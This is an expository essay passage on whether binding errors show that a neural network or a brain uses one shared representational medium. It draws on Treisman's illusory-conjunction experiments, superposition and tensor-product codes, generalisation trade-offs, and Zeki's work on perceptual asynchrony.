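# Binding errors as evidence that a neural network uses one shared representational medium

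## Binding errors and the question they raise about unity

A binding error, or illusory conjunction, is a report of an object that combines features belonging to different objects. For example, someone might glance at a red square and a green circle and then report a red circle. People make such errors when they look quickly or have to attend to something else. Artificial neural networks seem to make them as well. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, traced many of the mistakes that year's models made on crowded scenes to failures of this kind. These errors raise the question of whether they are evidence that the system making them represents many objects in one shared medium.

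### Features, objects and binding

Psychologists distinguish a dimension, such as colour or orientation, from a feature, which is one value on a dimension, such as red or vertical. An object, such as a letter or a vase, is whatever has the features. Binding means keeping track of which features belong to which object. Without binding, an observer could register every feature in a display (red, green, square and circle) and still not know whether it showed a red square beside a green circle or a red circle beside a green square.

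In ordinary life, people don't notice that they are binding features into objects. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, began with the example of a rose in a vase. People see the rose as red, its leaves as green and the vase as gray, and they are seldom aware of having seen a green rose or a red vase. This is weaker evidence that binding errors are rare than it seems. Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019), in *The eye that binds*, point out that when features are interchangeable, as with cars and their colours, nothing alerts people to a mistake unless they attend to the object, and attending to it corrects the mistake.

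### The 1982 experiments

In *A Feature Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) had proposed that vision first registers dimensions such as colour and shape separately, and that focused attention then joins the features of each object. If so, people should make errors in combining features when they have no time to attend to each object in turn. Treisman and Schmidt tried to produce these errors in five experiments. In the standard procedure, participants' main task was to identify two digits at the edges of a display, and their secondary task was to report on the items between the digits.

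Smith (1998) describes the first experiment in *The Priming of Visual Feature Integration and Illusory Conjunctions*. Three coloured letters appeared briefly in a row, with a black digit at either end. The letters came from the set T, S, N, O and X, and the colours were blue, brown, green, pink or yellow. Participants named the digits first, then any coloured letters they were confident of having seen. *Demystifying visual awareness* notes that the letters fell at the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest. The experimenters adjusted the display time to set the difficulty.

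Treisman reports in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* that participants assigned a colour that was present to the wrong letter on about one trial in three, nearly as often as they reported a correct pairing.

A high count of apparent binding errors proves little by itself, because other mistakes can produce the same report. Suppose the display held a green T, a blue S and a yellow X, and a participant reported a green S. The participant may have combined the green of the T with the shape of the S, but may also have misperceived the blue as green, or missed the colour of the S and guessed.

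Treisman and Schmidt estimated how many apparent binding errors came from misreading or guessing by counting feature errors, which are reports that include a feature absent from the display, such as a brown S. Someone who gets one feature of the blue S wrong can give eight wrong answers. Four of them borrow a feature from another letter in the display (green S, yellow S, blue T, blue X), and the other four include a feature that was not in the display (brown S, pink S, blue N, blue O). If misreadings and guesses fall evenly over the eight, they should produce as many apparent binding errors as feature errors. Participants made significantly more binding errors than feature errors. The argument depends on the assumption of an even spread, however, and a participant who half-remembers seeing green and guesses accordingly will not spread guesses evenly.

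Another of the experiments, described in Prinzmetal's *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (1981), used a yes-or-no search instead of free report. Participants again reported two digits, then said whether a particular coloured letter, such as a red N, had been among the three letters shown.

| Display, when the target is a red N | Example | What could produce a "yes" | Share of "yes" answers |
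|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | red N, green X, blue S | seeing the target | .68 |
| Conjunction display | green N, red X, blue S | misreading a feature, or joining the red to the N | .35 |
| Feature display | green N, brown X, blue S | misreading a feature | .22 |

Misreading alone produced a false "yes" on 22 percent of the feature displays. On the conjunction displays, where a neighbouring letter had the missing red, the figure rose to 35 percent. Misreading does not explain the extra 13 points, which make up a little over a third of the false alarms on those displays.

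A false report of a red N might not be a binding error. A participant could say yes after checking only that something was red and that there was an N, without joining the two features. To test this, Treisman and Schmidt showed five coloured letters and asked whether any two matched in both shape and colour. This task had no target whose features participants could check separately. Prinzmetal reports that the number of ways features could recombine into a false match predicted performance, over and above the number of features the letters shared.

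Prinzmetal's first experiment bears on the same worry. Twelve participants looked for a plus sign in displays of circles arranged in two lines. Some displays contained no plus but had a vertical stroke in one circle and a horizontal stroke in another, which participants could wrongly combine into a plus. They reported a plus on 22 percent of these displays when both strokes lay in the same line of circles and on 15 percent when they lay in different lines, although the distance between the strokes was the same. With two strokes of the same orientation, which cannot make a plus, the figures were 7 and 5 percent. Someone who merely counted strokes should report a plus equally often whether or not the strokes shared a line. Five of the twelve also remarked, unprompted, that they sometimes saw more pluses or more lines than the instructions had led them to expect, which is hard to reconcile with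 guessing, at least for those five.

The remaining experiments used shapes instead of letters. *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes a display of four coloured shapes in two rows between the digits. The shapes were circles or triangles, large or small, filled or hollow. A marker showed participants which shape to report only after the shapes had gone. Participants again attributed features of the other shapes to the marked one more often than they named features that no shape had. According to Treisman, the similarity of the objects made no difference: participants were as likely to report a large triangle filled with the blue of a small outlined circle as with the blue of another large triangle. So the colour appears to move between objects by itself, rather than the two whole objects blending.

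When Treisman and Schmidt dropped the digit task, the excess of binding errors disappeared. They took this as support for the role of attention, though later researchers have objected that the change also made the task easier in other respects. That dispute does not affect the most important finding here, which is that people report real features on the wrong objects more often than evenly spread misreadings and guesses would predict.

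### Two ways to encode an object

Whether a binding error can happen depends partly on how a system encodes objects. A representational medium is the set of units, or of directions in activity space, that a system uses to encode things. Objects share a medium when the system encodes them using the same set.

A compositional code represents an object by combining reusable feature codes, such as one for red and one for square. It is economical, and whatever the system learns about red triangles can carry over to other red things. But if it encodes two objects at once by adding their patterns in the same units, which is called superposition, it loses track of the pairing:

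red + square + green + circle = red + circle + green + square

A conjunctive code has a dedicated element for each combination, such as one for red-square and another for red-circle. The two scenes then activate different elements, so the code distinguishes them. However, a conjunctive code needs many more elements. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, it needs a thousand, while a compositional code needs thirty.

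Real systems can fall anywhere between these extremes, and models of human short-term memory show why it is risky to infer the code from the errors alone. In *A Probabilistic Palimpsest Model of Visual Short-term Memory*, a single population of units stores every item, and features end up on the wrong item when the codes are not conjunctive enough to tie them together, which fits the simple picture. *Neural Architecture for Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory*, however, presents a model that uses conjunctive codes and still produces swaps. The model uses a cue, such as location, to find the item to report. If noise corrupts the cue, the model can retrieve the wrong item's colour even though it stored every pairing correctly. A binding error therefore shows that a pairing went wrong somewhere between the display and the report, but not at which stage.

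### How a vision-language model takes in an image

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language models, or VLMs, which take images and text together. The usual design joins an image encoder to a language model. (Campbell and colleagues also count systems that generate images from text as VLMs.)

The encoder divides the image into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The patches then exchange information through a series of layers using attention, an operation in which one position retrieves information from others according to how well their vectors match. This is different from the human attention in the 1982 experiments. After these layers, the vector for a patch on the edge of the red square may carry information about the rest of the square and about the green circle.

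A connecting network then converts the encoder's output into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. These vectors enter the model's input alongside the words of the user's question. Each piece of the image and each word occupies a token position, which has its own activation vector. The language model is a transformer, a network built around attention, and it generates its answer one token at a time, drawing on all earlier positions.

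In this design, a large square covers many patches, and two small shapes may fall within one. But if the square and the circle are far apart, their features enter the model at different positions. If the model then answers "red circle", the error must have occurred later. The encoder may have mixed information from the two regions, or the language model may have looked up the colour at one position and the shape at another.

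### Three senses of unity

Philosophers use the word "binding" in their own way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) describes it as the process that ties features such as colour and shape into the experience of one object, and treats the unity of several objects experienced together as a further matter. Its example is a person conscious of both a computer and a car in the driveway. If consciousness of the two were not unified, that person could not say whether the car is the same colour as an icon on the screen, or whether the car or the computer is on the left. A system could in principle be good at binding features and bad at unifying objects, or the reverse. For example, it might describe each object perfectly but be unable to compare them.

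"Unity" covers at least three things that are easily confused. A system has representational unity when it integrates its contents into one connected representation, for example of a single scene. It has access unity when several of its contents are available to the same further processes, such as report and reasoning. Experiences have phenomenal unity when there is something it is like to have them together, as when a person feels a pain and hears a noise as parts of one experience.

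Suppose a warehouse has two cameras, and a program keeps a separate list of what each one shows. The program can use both lists to answer a question or plan a delivery, so their contents have access unity. But it lacks representational unity, because nothing in it represents how the two views fit together. It can't work out, for example, whether the red crate on one list is to the left of the green drum on the other. Another program merges the two views into a single floor plan, but the component that answers questions can read only the east half, and the component that steers the forklifts only the west half. This plan has representational unity, but its contents lack access unity. Few people would think there is anything it is like to be either program, and if there isn't, neither program has phenomenal unity.

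### What a red circle could mean

The mistaken report of a red circle, when the square was the red object, could come from too much sharing between objects. If the system encoded both objects in the same units for colour and the same units for shape, it could assign the square's red to the circle, and encoding one object would make it less accurate about the other. Researchers call this loss of accuracy interference. If the system had encoded each object entirely separately, it could not have mixed up their features in this way. On this reading, the error is evidence of a common medium, and so perhaps of representational unity.

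The same report could come from too little joining of features. The system may have registered red in one place and a circle in another without joining each to the features it belonged with. On this fragmentation reading, binding errors show that the system has separate parts that fail to combine their contents, so a more unified system would make fewer of them.

These two readings can both be true. A colour map that covers the whole scene is shared between the square and the circle, but it may be cut off from the shape map. The two objects would then share a medium even though colour and shape do not. Anyone who argues from binding errors to unity therefore has to say which things share the medium and which sense of unity they mean.

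A binding error may not show whether a network uses one shared representational medium. A participant who remembers seeing red but not where, and who must answer, may well say "red circle". A system that stored both objects correctly but retrieved the wrong one may give the same answer. Systems with very different internal layouts can forget, guess or retrieve the wrong item, so the error alone is poor evidence of which layout a system has. These explanations all allow for occasional errors of this kind, but they may make different predictions about which displays produce them most often, what information remains in the system when they occur, and what would prevent them.

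## The case that binding errors reveal one shared medium

The argument from binding errors to a shared medium has two premises and two conclusions:

1. In a binding error, a person or a network recombines features of objects that are present together.
2. A system with a dedicated code for each combination of features would not make such errors, except by accident.
3. So the objects draw on common resources: the system encodes them with the same reusable feature codes.
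4. So the system has, to that extent, one representational medium.

Campbell and colleagues take the argument as far as step 3. They found that vision-language models made more mistakes on scenes that offered more chances to recombine features. They argue that if the models used a conjunctive code, the representations of different objects would not interfere and there would be no binding problem. Since the models do have this problem, they conclude that the models must use compositional codes. This conclusion is surprising because it treats a failure as evidence of a strength, a code that can represent combinations the model has never encountered.

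Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) make the same inference more cautiously in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, writing that a system with such errors "likely" relies on compositional representations and on processing several items in parallel. Neither paper discusses unity, so Step 4 extends their claim and needs its own defence.

### How often a dedicated code would go wrong by accident

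Errors can be evidence about a code because some codes are more prone to them than others. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) describes binding as a problem that comes from how a particular visual system works, not from vision as such. But a system with dedicated codes is still noisy, and some of its mistakes will look like binding errors, so the strength of Premise 2 depends on how well we can estimate the number of these mistakes.

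Suppose a system has one unit for each combination of ten colours and ten shapes, and it sees a red square and a green circle. Suppose also that noise is equally likely to activate any of the 98 wrong units. Only two of these, red circle and green square, recombine features from the scene, so about 2 percent of the system's errors would look like binding errors.

A more realistic system might confuse a red square mainly with things that share its colour or shape, which are the nine other red shapes and the squares in nine other colours. Two of these 18 are again recombinations, which makes 11 percent. If a system registers all the features correctly but keeps no record of which go together, all its errors are recombinations. A high proportion of recombinations is therefore good evidence against a dedicated code, but a single error such as a red circle is not.

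This arithmetic assumes that the noise is independent of what else is in the scene. The assumption fails for the conjunctive model of working memory described earlier, which retrieves the wrong item when its cue is noisy. Because that item comes from the same display, far more than 11 percent of the model's errors are recombinations. Premise 2 is safe for errors in encoding the objects, but not for errors in retrieving them.

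### The superposition catastrophe

A compositional code can produce recombinations even without noise. Suppose four units represent red, green, square and circle, in that order. A red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a green circle is (0, 1, 0, 1), so their sum is (1, 1, 1, 1). A red circle, (1, 0, 0, 1), and a green square, (0, 1, 1, 0), have the same sum, so nothing that receives only the sum can determine which scene produced it. If n objects all differ in colour and in shape, the sum is consistent with n! ways of pairing the colours with the shapes: 2 for two objects, 24 for four, and 40,320 for eight.

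In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg calls this the superposition catastrophe. He illustrates it with an example from Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the earliest neural networks. Rosenblatt imagined a visual system with four neurons. One responds to triangles and one to squares, wherever they appear. A third responds to any object in the upper half of the visual field, and the fourth to any object in the lower half. An output neuron is supposed to detect a square in the upper half, so it fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. When a triangle appears in the upper half and a square in the lower half, all four neurons become active, and the output neuron fires even though the square is in the lower half.

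Von der Malsburg connects this mistake with the errors people make when they have too little time to look. He writes that the features of the separate objects fuse into "one indistinct whole". That is about as close as this literature comes to describing binding errors as a kind of unity, but he is describing what goes wrong.

The mistake arises because the shape neurons ignore position. Separate triangle neurons for the upper and lower halves would prevent it, but the system would have to learn to recognise triangles twice. Dedicated units for each pairing of colour and shape would likewise prevent mismatches, but they require more units: with ten colours and ten shapes, a compositional code needs 20 units and a dedicated code needs 100. Von der Malsburg concludes that neurons can encode some combinations but never all, because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of neurons.

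He also argues that a brain can immediately activate a new group of existing neurons, but cannot create a new neuron for a combination at the moment it appears. Yet someone who has never seen a turquoise hexagon can recognise one on sight. This is evidence for reusable feature codes that does not depend on errors, and it makes step 3 more plausible.

### Shared units that keep the pairing

Not every system with a shared medium makes binding errors. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed in 1990 how a network could store several objects in the same units and still keep their features paired. His method, the tensor product, multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another. If red is (1, 0), green is (0, 1), square is (1, 0) and circle is (0, 1), then each coloured shape becomes a grid of four numbers, and the system stores several shapes by adding their grids.

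| Scene | Sum of features (red, green, square, circle) | Sum of tensor products (red-square, red-circle, green-square, green-circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and green circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Red circle and green square | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The sums of features are identical, but the sums of tensor products differ.

In this tiny example each unit stands for one combination, so the tensor product is a dedicated code. The two differ when every feature is a pattern over many units. If each colour is a pattern over ten units and each shape is a pattern over another ten, their product is a pattern over 100 units. A red square and a green circle may then each activate all 100 to some degree. The system adds the two patterns in the same units, and the sum preserves which colour goes with which shape. Such a system has a shared medium but, without noise, makes no binding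 errors.

The four-step argument is consistent with this, because it is an inference from errors to a shared medium and doesn't require that a shared medium produce errors. The absence of errors is no evidence of separate media.

Ross Gayler points out in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* that binding two vectors of n entries with a tensor product takes n² entries, and that the number grows exponentially when the system binds pairs to further pairs. He favours a family of methods, called vector symbolic architectures, that compress the product back into n entries. One of them multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. According to *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021), problems such as the superposition catastrophe led researchers to add a binding operation of this kind.

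Binding features in pairs does not remove every ambiguity. In Gayler's example, a system binds "little" to "star" and "red" to "star", and adds the results:

(little × star) + (red × star) = (little + red) × star

The sum is the same whether the scene contains a little star and a red star or one little red star. To tell these scenes apart, the system also needs a marker that identifies each object as a separate individual, and Gayler shows how it can compute this marker from the object's features.

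In von der Malsburg's own solution, the neurons for red and square fire together at one moment, and the neurons for green and circle fire together a moment later. Because the groups fire at different times, every object can use the same neurons. But only a few groups can fire in turn within the fraction of a second that a quick response allows. If brains work this way, people should make binding errors mostly when they are in a hurry, and they do. The hypothesis remains controversial, but it describes another system in which a shared medium leads to errors only under pressure.

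### Exact ambiguity and random crosstalk

Adding patterns in the same units also causes crosstalk, a milder problem than the superposition catastrophe. More units reduce crosstalk, but no number of units removes the ambiguity in a plain sum of features.

Suppose a system adds M vectors in d units, and each vector has length 1 and points in a random direction. To check whether red is present, the system takes the dot product of the sum with the vector for red: it multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. If red is one of the M vectors, it contributes exactly 1. Each of the other M − 1 vectors contributes a random amount, positive or negative, with a typical size of 1/√d. Since these amounts partly cancel, the noise grows only with the square root of their number:

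noise ≈ √((M − 1) / d)

| Vectors in the sum (M) | 100 units | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (red, square, green, circle) | 0.17 | 0.055 | 0.017 |
| 20 (ten objects with two features each) | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.044 |

With a signal of 1 and crosstalk of this size, a system that reports a feature whenever the total exceeds one half will miss red about one time in eight with 20 vectors in 100 units, and about one time in 7,000 with 1,000 units. For a network with thousands of units in each layer, random crosstalk from a handful of objects should be negligible. But red + square + green + circle is the same sum as red + circle + green + square, however many units the network has.

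Random crosstalk also fails to explain why binding errors outnumber other errors. If a vector symbolic architecture stores red-square and green-circle as bound pairs and then looks up the circle's colour, it gets green plus some noise from the other pair. With random vectors, this noise is no more like red than blue, so the system should wrongly return "blue" as often as "red". Treisman and Schmidt's participants, however, wrongly reported the colour of another item in the display more often than a colour that was absent.

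The prediction changes if the system encodes similar shapes with similar vectors. Suppose the dot product of the vectors for square and circle is 0.3 instead of roughly zero. Looking up the colour of the circle now gives green plus 0.3 times red, plus noise. Red therefore tends to score higher than blue, and when the noise is large enough, the answer will sometimes be red.

A code that stores every pairing can thus still produce recombinations. This is a problem for Campbell and colleagues' claim that a binding problem implies a compositional code. It is less of a problem for the claim that the objects share resources, because both bound pairs in this example occupy the same units.

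"Superposition" has another meaning in neural network research that also involves crosstalk. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines it as the ability of a layer with n dimensions to represent many more than n features. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. In this sense, features share units regardless of how many objects the scene contains.

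*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) proposes that this kind of sharing damages binding. If one neuron responds both to red and to squares, the model may mistake a red circle for a green square. The paper describes a neuron that responded most to images with squares, circles and the colour pink. If the hypothesis is right, some binding errors reflect units shared by different features rather than by different objects. Errors from overloaded neurons should cluster on particular pairs of features, such as pink and square, while the superposition catastrophe should affect any features that occur in the same scene.

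### Why a system would accept the cost

In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue that the problems caused by reusable codes come with the ability to generalise. They call this the "curse of generalization". Their title refers to the psychologist George Miller, who noticed in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory and can distinguish only about seven musical tones. Miller suspected that the match was a coincidence.

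Frankland and colleagues identify compositionality and similarity as two properties of a code that help a system to generalise. Similarity means, for example, that the code for red is closer to the code for orange than to the code for blue, so someone who knows that red berries are poisonous can be wary of orange ones. But similar codes are easier to mistake for each other, and the risk rises with the number of items the system has to keep apart.

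To measure the trade-off, they built a simple model with two dimensions, such as colour and position, and 256 values on each, for 65,536 possible items. They gave the model two tests. In the similarity test, the model received two items and had to choose the one closer to a third. In the identification test, it held a set of items, received one feature of one of them, and had to report that item's other feature. They then varied how far the codes for neighbouring values overlapped.

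With almost no overlap, the model identified items nearly perfectly but did poorly on the similarity test. For a set of 256 items, it transmitted the full 8 bits needed to pick out one item. As the overlap increased, its similarity judgments improved up to a point, but it identified items less well. It then transmitted at most about 3 bits, enough to pick out one item from eight, whatever the size of the set.

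This result is awkward for the argument because the model stored each item's two features side by side, so it always had a record of which colour went with which position. Its capacity was still severely limited, because similar items competed when it looked one of them up. A limit of a few items, in a person or a network, is therefore not a sign that features are no longer bound to their objects.

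Frankland and colleagues also built a neural network that stores pairings by strengthening the connections between units that are active together. It stores all the pairings in a display in one set of connections, so the objects share connections as well as units. The researchers based its codes for location and colour on measurements of how finely people can distinguish locations and colours. Like people, the network recalled three or four coloured squares almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell steeply when there were more.

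This work bears mainly on step 3. It gives a reason to expect common codes in any system that must handle new situations, which makes them a more likely explanation when binding errors occur. It offers little support for premise 2, since the abstract model reaches its limit with every pair of features already bound.

### A theorem about identification and generalisation

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) state the trade-off as a set of theorems in *Bound by semanticity*. They simplify similarity to all or nothing, so that two items count as similar if the distance between them is at most a threshold ε, and as entirely dissimilar otherwise. The key quantity is b, the probability that a randomly drawn item falls within ε of a given one. The system makes fine distinctions when b is small and treats most items as alike when b is large.

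In the identification test, the system holds n items and then receives a probe that is identical to one of them. It has to say which. Each of the other n − 1 items has a probability b of being close enough to the probe to count as similar. If k of them are, the system has k + 1 equally good candidates and picks the right one with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaging over all values of k gives the probability of a correct identification:

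p_I = (1 − (1 − b)^n) / (n × b)

With b = 0.5 and two items, the other item is not similar to the probe half the time, and the system is then certain to be right. The rest of the time it guesses between the two items and is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.75, which matches the formula. With four items the formula gives (1 − 0.0625)/2, or 0.47, and with eight it gives 0.25. For large n the result is close to 1/(nb), so doubling the number of items roughly halves the accuracy.

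In the generalisation test, the probe is a new item, and the system has to identify which stored item is nearest to it. With two stored items, it is always right if exactly one of them lies within the threshold, and otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is 1/2 + b − b², which is highest when b = 0.5.

| b | Generalisation, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Identification, 4 items | Identification, 8 items |
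|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Setting b at 0.5 is best for generalising from two items, but it makes a system much worse at identifying one item among eight. Raising b above 0.5 makes the system worse at both tasks.

Nurisso and colleagues describe these laws as universal, meaning that they hold for many kinds of stimulus, but they rest on several assumptions. The items are drawn independently from one distribution over a space with a measure of distance, such as a colour wheel. The probability of landing within a given distance of a point grows smoothly with that distance (it is absolutely continuous), so exact ties have probability zero. The system chooses each item with probability proportional to its similarity to the probe, and guesses if nothing is similar. The formulas above also assume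 that b is the same everywhere in the space and that items beyond the threshold have exactly zero similarity to the probe. If b varies, the probability of identification is an average over the space. If noise leaves distant items with some similarity to the probe, the system does worse on both tests with two items.

The evidence that real networks behave like this is uneven. The clearest case is a small network that had to pass 50 stimuli through 10 hidden units. When the researchers trained it only to reproduce its input, it got better at identification but not at generalisation. When they trained it to judge which stimuli were close together on a circle, it improved at both until it reached the limit, then got better at identification and worse at generalisation. Its similarity function declined gradually, so a version of the theorem that allows for this fitted it better than the all-or-nothing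 version. A larger network for recognising birds showed a similar trade-off. The more weight its training gave to judging which species were close relatives, the worse it became at naming the species.

The researchers also ran narrower tests on language models and vision-language models. They told language models the birth years of two people and asked which was closer to a third year, and they asked vision-language models which of four shapes was nearest to a red cross. Accuracy dropped as the distances grew, which supports the assumption that similarity has a limited range. Neither test measured whether identification collapses as the number of items increases.

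The main limitation for the argument about binding errors, which Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge, is that their theorems assume representations that are not compositional. Each item is a single point, with no separate colour or shape that could be assigned to another item. The theorems therefore explain why a system might mistake one whole object for another, but not why it would report a red circle after seeing a red square and a green circle. Like the work of Frankland and colleagues, they support step 3 indirectly, by explaining why a system that generalises would tolerate interference, but they do not strengthen or weaken either premise.

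They also do not support step 4, because the derivation does not require the items to occupy the same units. If the system kept each item in a separate store, compared the probe with every item, and chose in proportion to similarity, its accuracy would fall in the same way.

### From common resources to one medium

Step 4 makes a modest claim if the words "to that extent" are read strictly. If an error in the encoding assigns a square's red to a circle, the same colour units must have served both objects. It does not follow that those units also encode sounds, plans or memories.

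Psychologists have had a similar dispute about why people struggle to do two things at once. The traditional explanation is that demanding tasks all pass through one central mechanism of limited capacity. The alternative is that tasks interfere only when they need the same local resource. Naming a colour and naming a shape interfere with each other, for instance, because both use the codes for speech sounds. Frankland and colleagues report that computational work increasingly supports the local explanation. A system could have dozens of local resources, each shared among objects and prone to binding errors, without having a medium common to them all. Showing that a system has a single medium would therefore require finding recombinations across many kinds of content, not just among coloured shapes.

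A more ambitious defence of step 4 starts from the benefits of sharing. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that a system can compare objects only if it represents them in a common format. To judge that two things have the same colour, it has to encode the colour of each in the same way. They note that a simple network could avoid the superposition catastrophe by learning separate features for each object, but the objects would then be hard to compare.

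This suggests that binding errors and the ability to compare objects have a common source. In the philosophers' example of the car and the computer, being able to compare the two was the mark of being conscious of both together. If comparison requires common codes, and common codes expose a system to binding errors, then the errors are a by-product of the kind of integration that representational unity requires. Greff and colleagues treat the mixing of features as a defect and look for ways to eliminate it, and they do not argue that it is a by-product of such integration.

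Some of the designs they survey also show a weakness in this defence. A network can give each object its own set of units, called a slot, and use the same connection weights to fill every slot. The slots then have a common format, so the network can compare the objects, but it never adds the features of one object to those of another. Comparison therefore requires a common format, but not the common units that make a medium shared. Greff and colleagues point out that slots are a special case of the tensor product. If the system binds each object to a tag, and each tag is a vector with a single 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, every object ends up in its own block of units, whereas with other tags the objects overlap.

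A network with slots could give the same wrong answer if it retrieved the circle's colour by adding the colours from all the slots, each weighted by how similar the shape in that slot was to a circle. If square and circle had a similarity of 0.3, it would get green plus 0.3 of red, as before. To defend step 4, one has to show that the features mixed in a common set of units, and not only when the network retrieved them.

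Complete mixing would not support unity either. A bare sum of features is a fully shared medium, but a system that has only the sum lists the features in a scene without representing the scene. It cannot compare the colour of the square with the colour of the circle, because it has no record of which colour belongs to which shape. The best evidence for both a shared medium and representational unity would come from a system that compares objects well, demonstrably encodes them in the same units, and makes occasional binding errors, with more errors when the objects are similar.

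## The case that binding errors reveal separate parts

Defenders of the fragmentation reading start from the fact that a person shown a red square and a green circle can report a red circle only if the red can be separated from the square. In their view, separate systems process colour, shape and motion independently, and a later process joins the results, sometimes wrongly. On this account, binding errors reveal a division that people don't notice when the results are joined correctly.

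The neuroscientist Semir Zeki concludes from this picture that each person has many visual consciousnesses. His main evidence is a kind of mispairing in time.

### Colours paired with earlier movements

In 1997 Zeki and Konstantinos Moutoussis showed people a pattern that kept switching between red and green and between moving up and moving down. Participants reported which colour they saw with which direction. Colour and direction switched at the same rate, but the experimenters varied the lag between them. If people perceive colour and motion equally fast, their reports should match the pairings on the screen.

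Moutoussis (2012) reports in *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention* that people paired each colour with the direction of motion that had been on the screen about 100 milliseconds earlier. He and Zeki inferred that people perceive an object's colour that much sooner than its direction of motion. In *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain*, Zeki (2015) estimates that people perceive colour about 80 milliseconds before motion and 40 milliseconds before orientation.

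Suppose each colour and each direction lasts 250 milliseconds, and people perceive motion 100 milliseconds later than colour. This lag would make them pair some colours with the wrong directions.

| When red appears | Share of the red period with upward motion on the screen | Share with upward motion as perceived |
|---|---|---|
| As upward motion starts | 100% | 60% |
| 125 ms after upward motion starts | 50% | 90% |
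| 125 ms before upward motion starts | 50% | 10% |

In the last two rows, red coincides equally with both directions on the screen, so a viewer with no lag would have no reason to prefer either pairing. A consistent preference that reverses with the order indicates a lag.

Participants might have seen the pairings correctly but been biased in how they reported them. Arnold and colleagues addressed this in 2001 with an aftereffect. After someone watches a pattern that is red when it turns one way and green when it turns the other, a stationary red pattern seems to turn opposite to the direction that was paired with red. The illusion therefore shows which colour and motion the visual system associated, without anyone having to report a pairing. Moutoussis reports that the aftereffect showed the same kind of lag.

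In these errors, the participant joins a colour to a movement from an earlier moment, whereas an illusory conjunction, such as the report of a red circle, joins features of two objects that are present together. The lag was also the same when the colours appeared on one half of the screen and the moving pattern on the other. The experiment therefore tests whether two systems operate with the same timing, not whether two objects share a colour code.

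### From separate timing to separate consciousnesses

Zeki reasons that if some mechanism waited for every system to finish before anything became conscious, people would not mispair a colour and a movement that appear together. Because people do mispair them, he concludes that there is no such mechanism. He infers that activity at each stage of each system can become conscious without further processing. In 1999 he and Andreas Bartels called the resulting experiences "microconsciousnesses", one for colour, another for motion, and so on. On this view, these are joined after perception and outside the visual areas. Zeki suggests that very short-term memory in the hippocampus may join them, though he calls the details speculation.

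Zeki also cites cases of brain damage. Times Higher Education's *Diffuse consciousness* reports his example of people with carbon monoxide poisoning who can no longer see form, motion or depth but can sometimes still see and name colours. Other patients, blinded by damage to the primary visual cortex, are still conscious of fast movement. He also cites evidence that people without brain damage make errors about an object's colour independently of errors about its orientation, even when they attend to both.

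The cases of brain damage suggest that a person can experience colour without experiencing motion, but Zeki needs the timing results to show that the two experiences are separate in someone who has both.

In 2002, Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston suggested that the brain attaches time markers to noticeable changes and pairs attributes by matching the markers. They proposed that the apparent lag comes from errors in this matching rather than from slower perception of motion. A switch from red to green is a simple transition, but a reversal of direction is a change in how position is changing, which is harder to detect. When the changes come quickly, people therefore match the colour switch to the wrong event. *Probing perceptual asynchrony*, a commentary on their work, concludes that how the brain codes when an event happened has to be distinguished from how it codes what happened. If so,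 a movement could seem late even if it reached consciousness on time.

Three findings supported their view. People reacted to the motion changes as quickly as to the colour changes. The apparent lag shrank when the alternation was slow, and it reversed when colour changed gradually and position jumped abruptly.

Moutoussis answers most of these objections. A fixed lag of 100 milliseconds takes up 40 percent of a 250-millisecond colour period but only 5 percent of a two-second one, so the effect should fade at slow rates. In the reversal experiment, participants paired positions with directions of colour change, which is a different task from pairing colours with motion. People also mispair colour with orientation, although both change by simple transitions. The lag also shrinks when the two directions of motion are not fully opposite, which the time-marker account did not predict. He concedes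 that the equal reaction times remain an open question for his view. A later version of the marker theory also accepts some differences in processing time, so the evidence favours a real difference in speed.

But a difference in speed is not enough to establish Zeki's conclusion. Lo and Zeki (2014), in *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, found a similar lag within motion alone. Participants paired dots moving up and down with dots alternating between moving up and moving right, and they perceived the up-and-right motion sooner, although the same visual areas process both. If each difference in timing marks a separate consciousness, motion alone must involve several. Zeki accepts something close to this, since he thinks different cells in one area may produce conscious experience at different times. But one could equally conclude that timing is a poor way to count consciousnesses.

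The lag is also short compared with the experiences. In the first row of the table, red and upward motion overlap for 150 of the 250 milliseconds. A person can have two experiences together for most of their duration even if they begin at different moments, as when hearing a chord whose notes start at slightly different times. To infer phenomenal disunity from asynchrony, Zeki would need to show that a person does not have the experiences together even while they overlap.

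Participants must also have access to both the colour and the direction to report a pairing, so these contents have access unity. Moutoussis recognises the difficulty and suggests that experiences are joined by occurring at the same time. He then asks why the colour one person sees is not joined to the motion someone else sees at the same moment. He says the answer probably has to do with sharing a brain, but he leaves the question open. A theory of separate consciousnesses still needs something common to them all to explain why they belong to one person.

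### Feature maps and the patient R.M.

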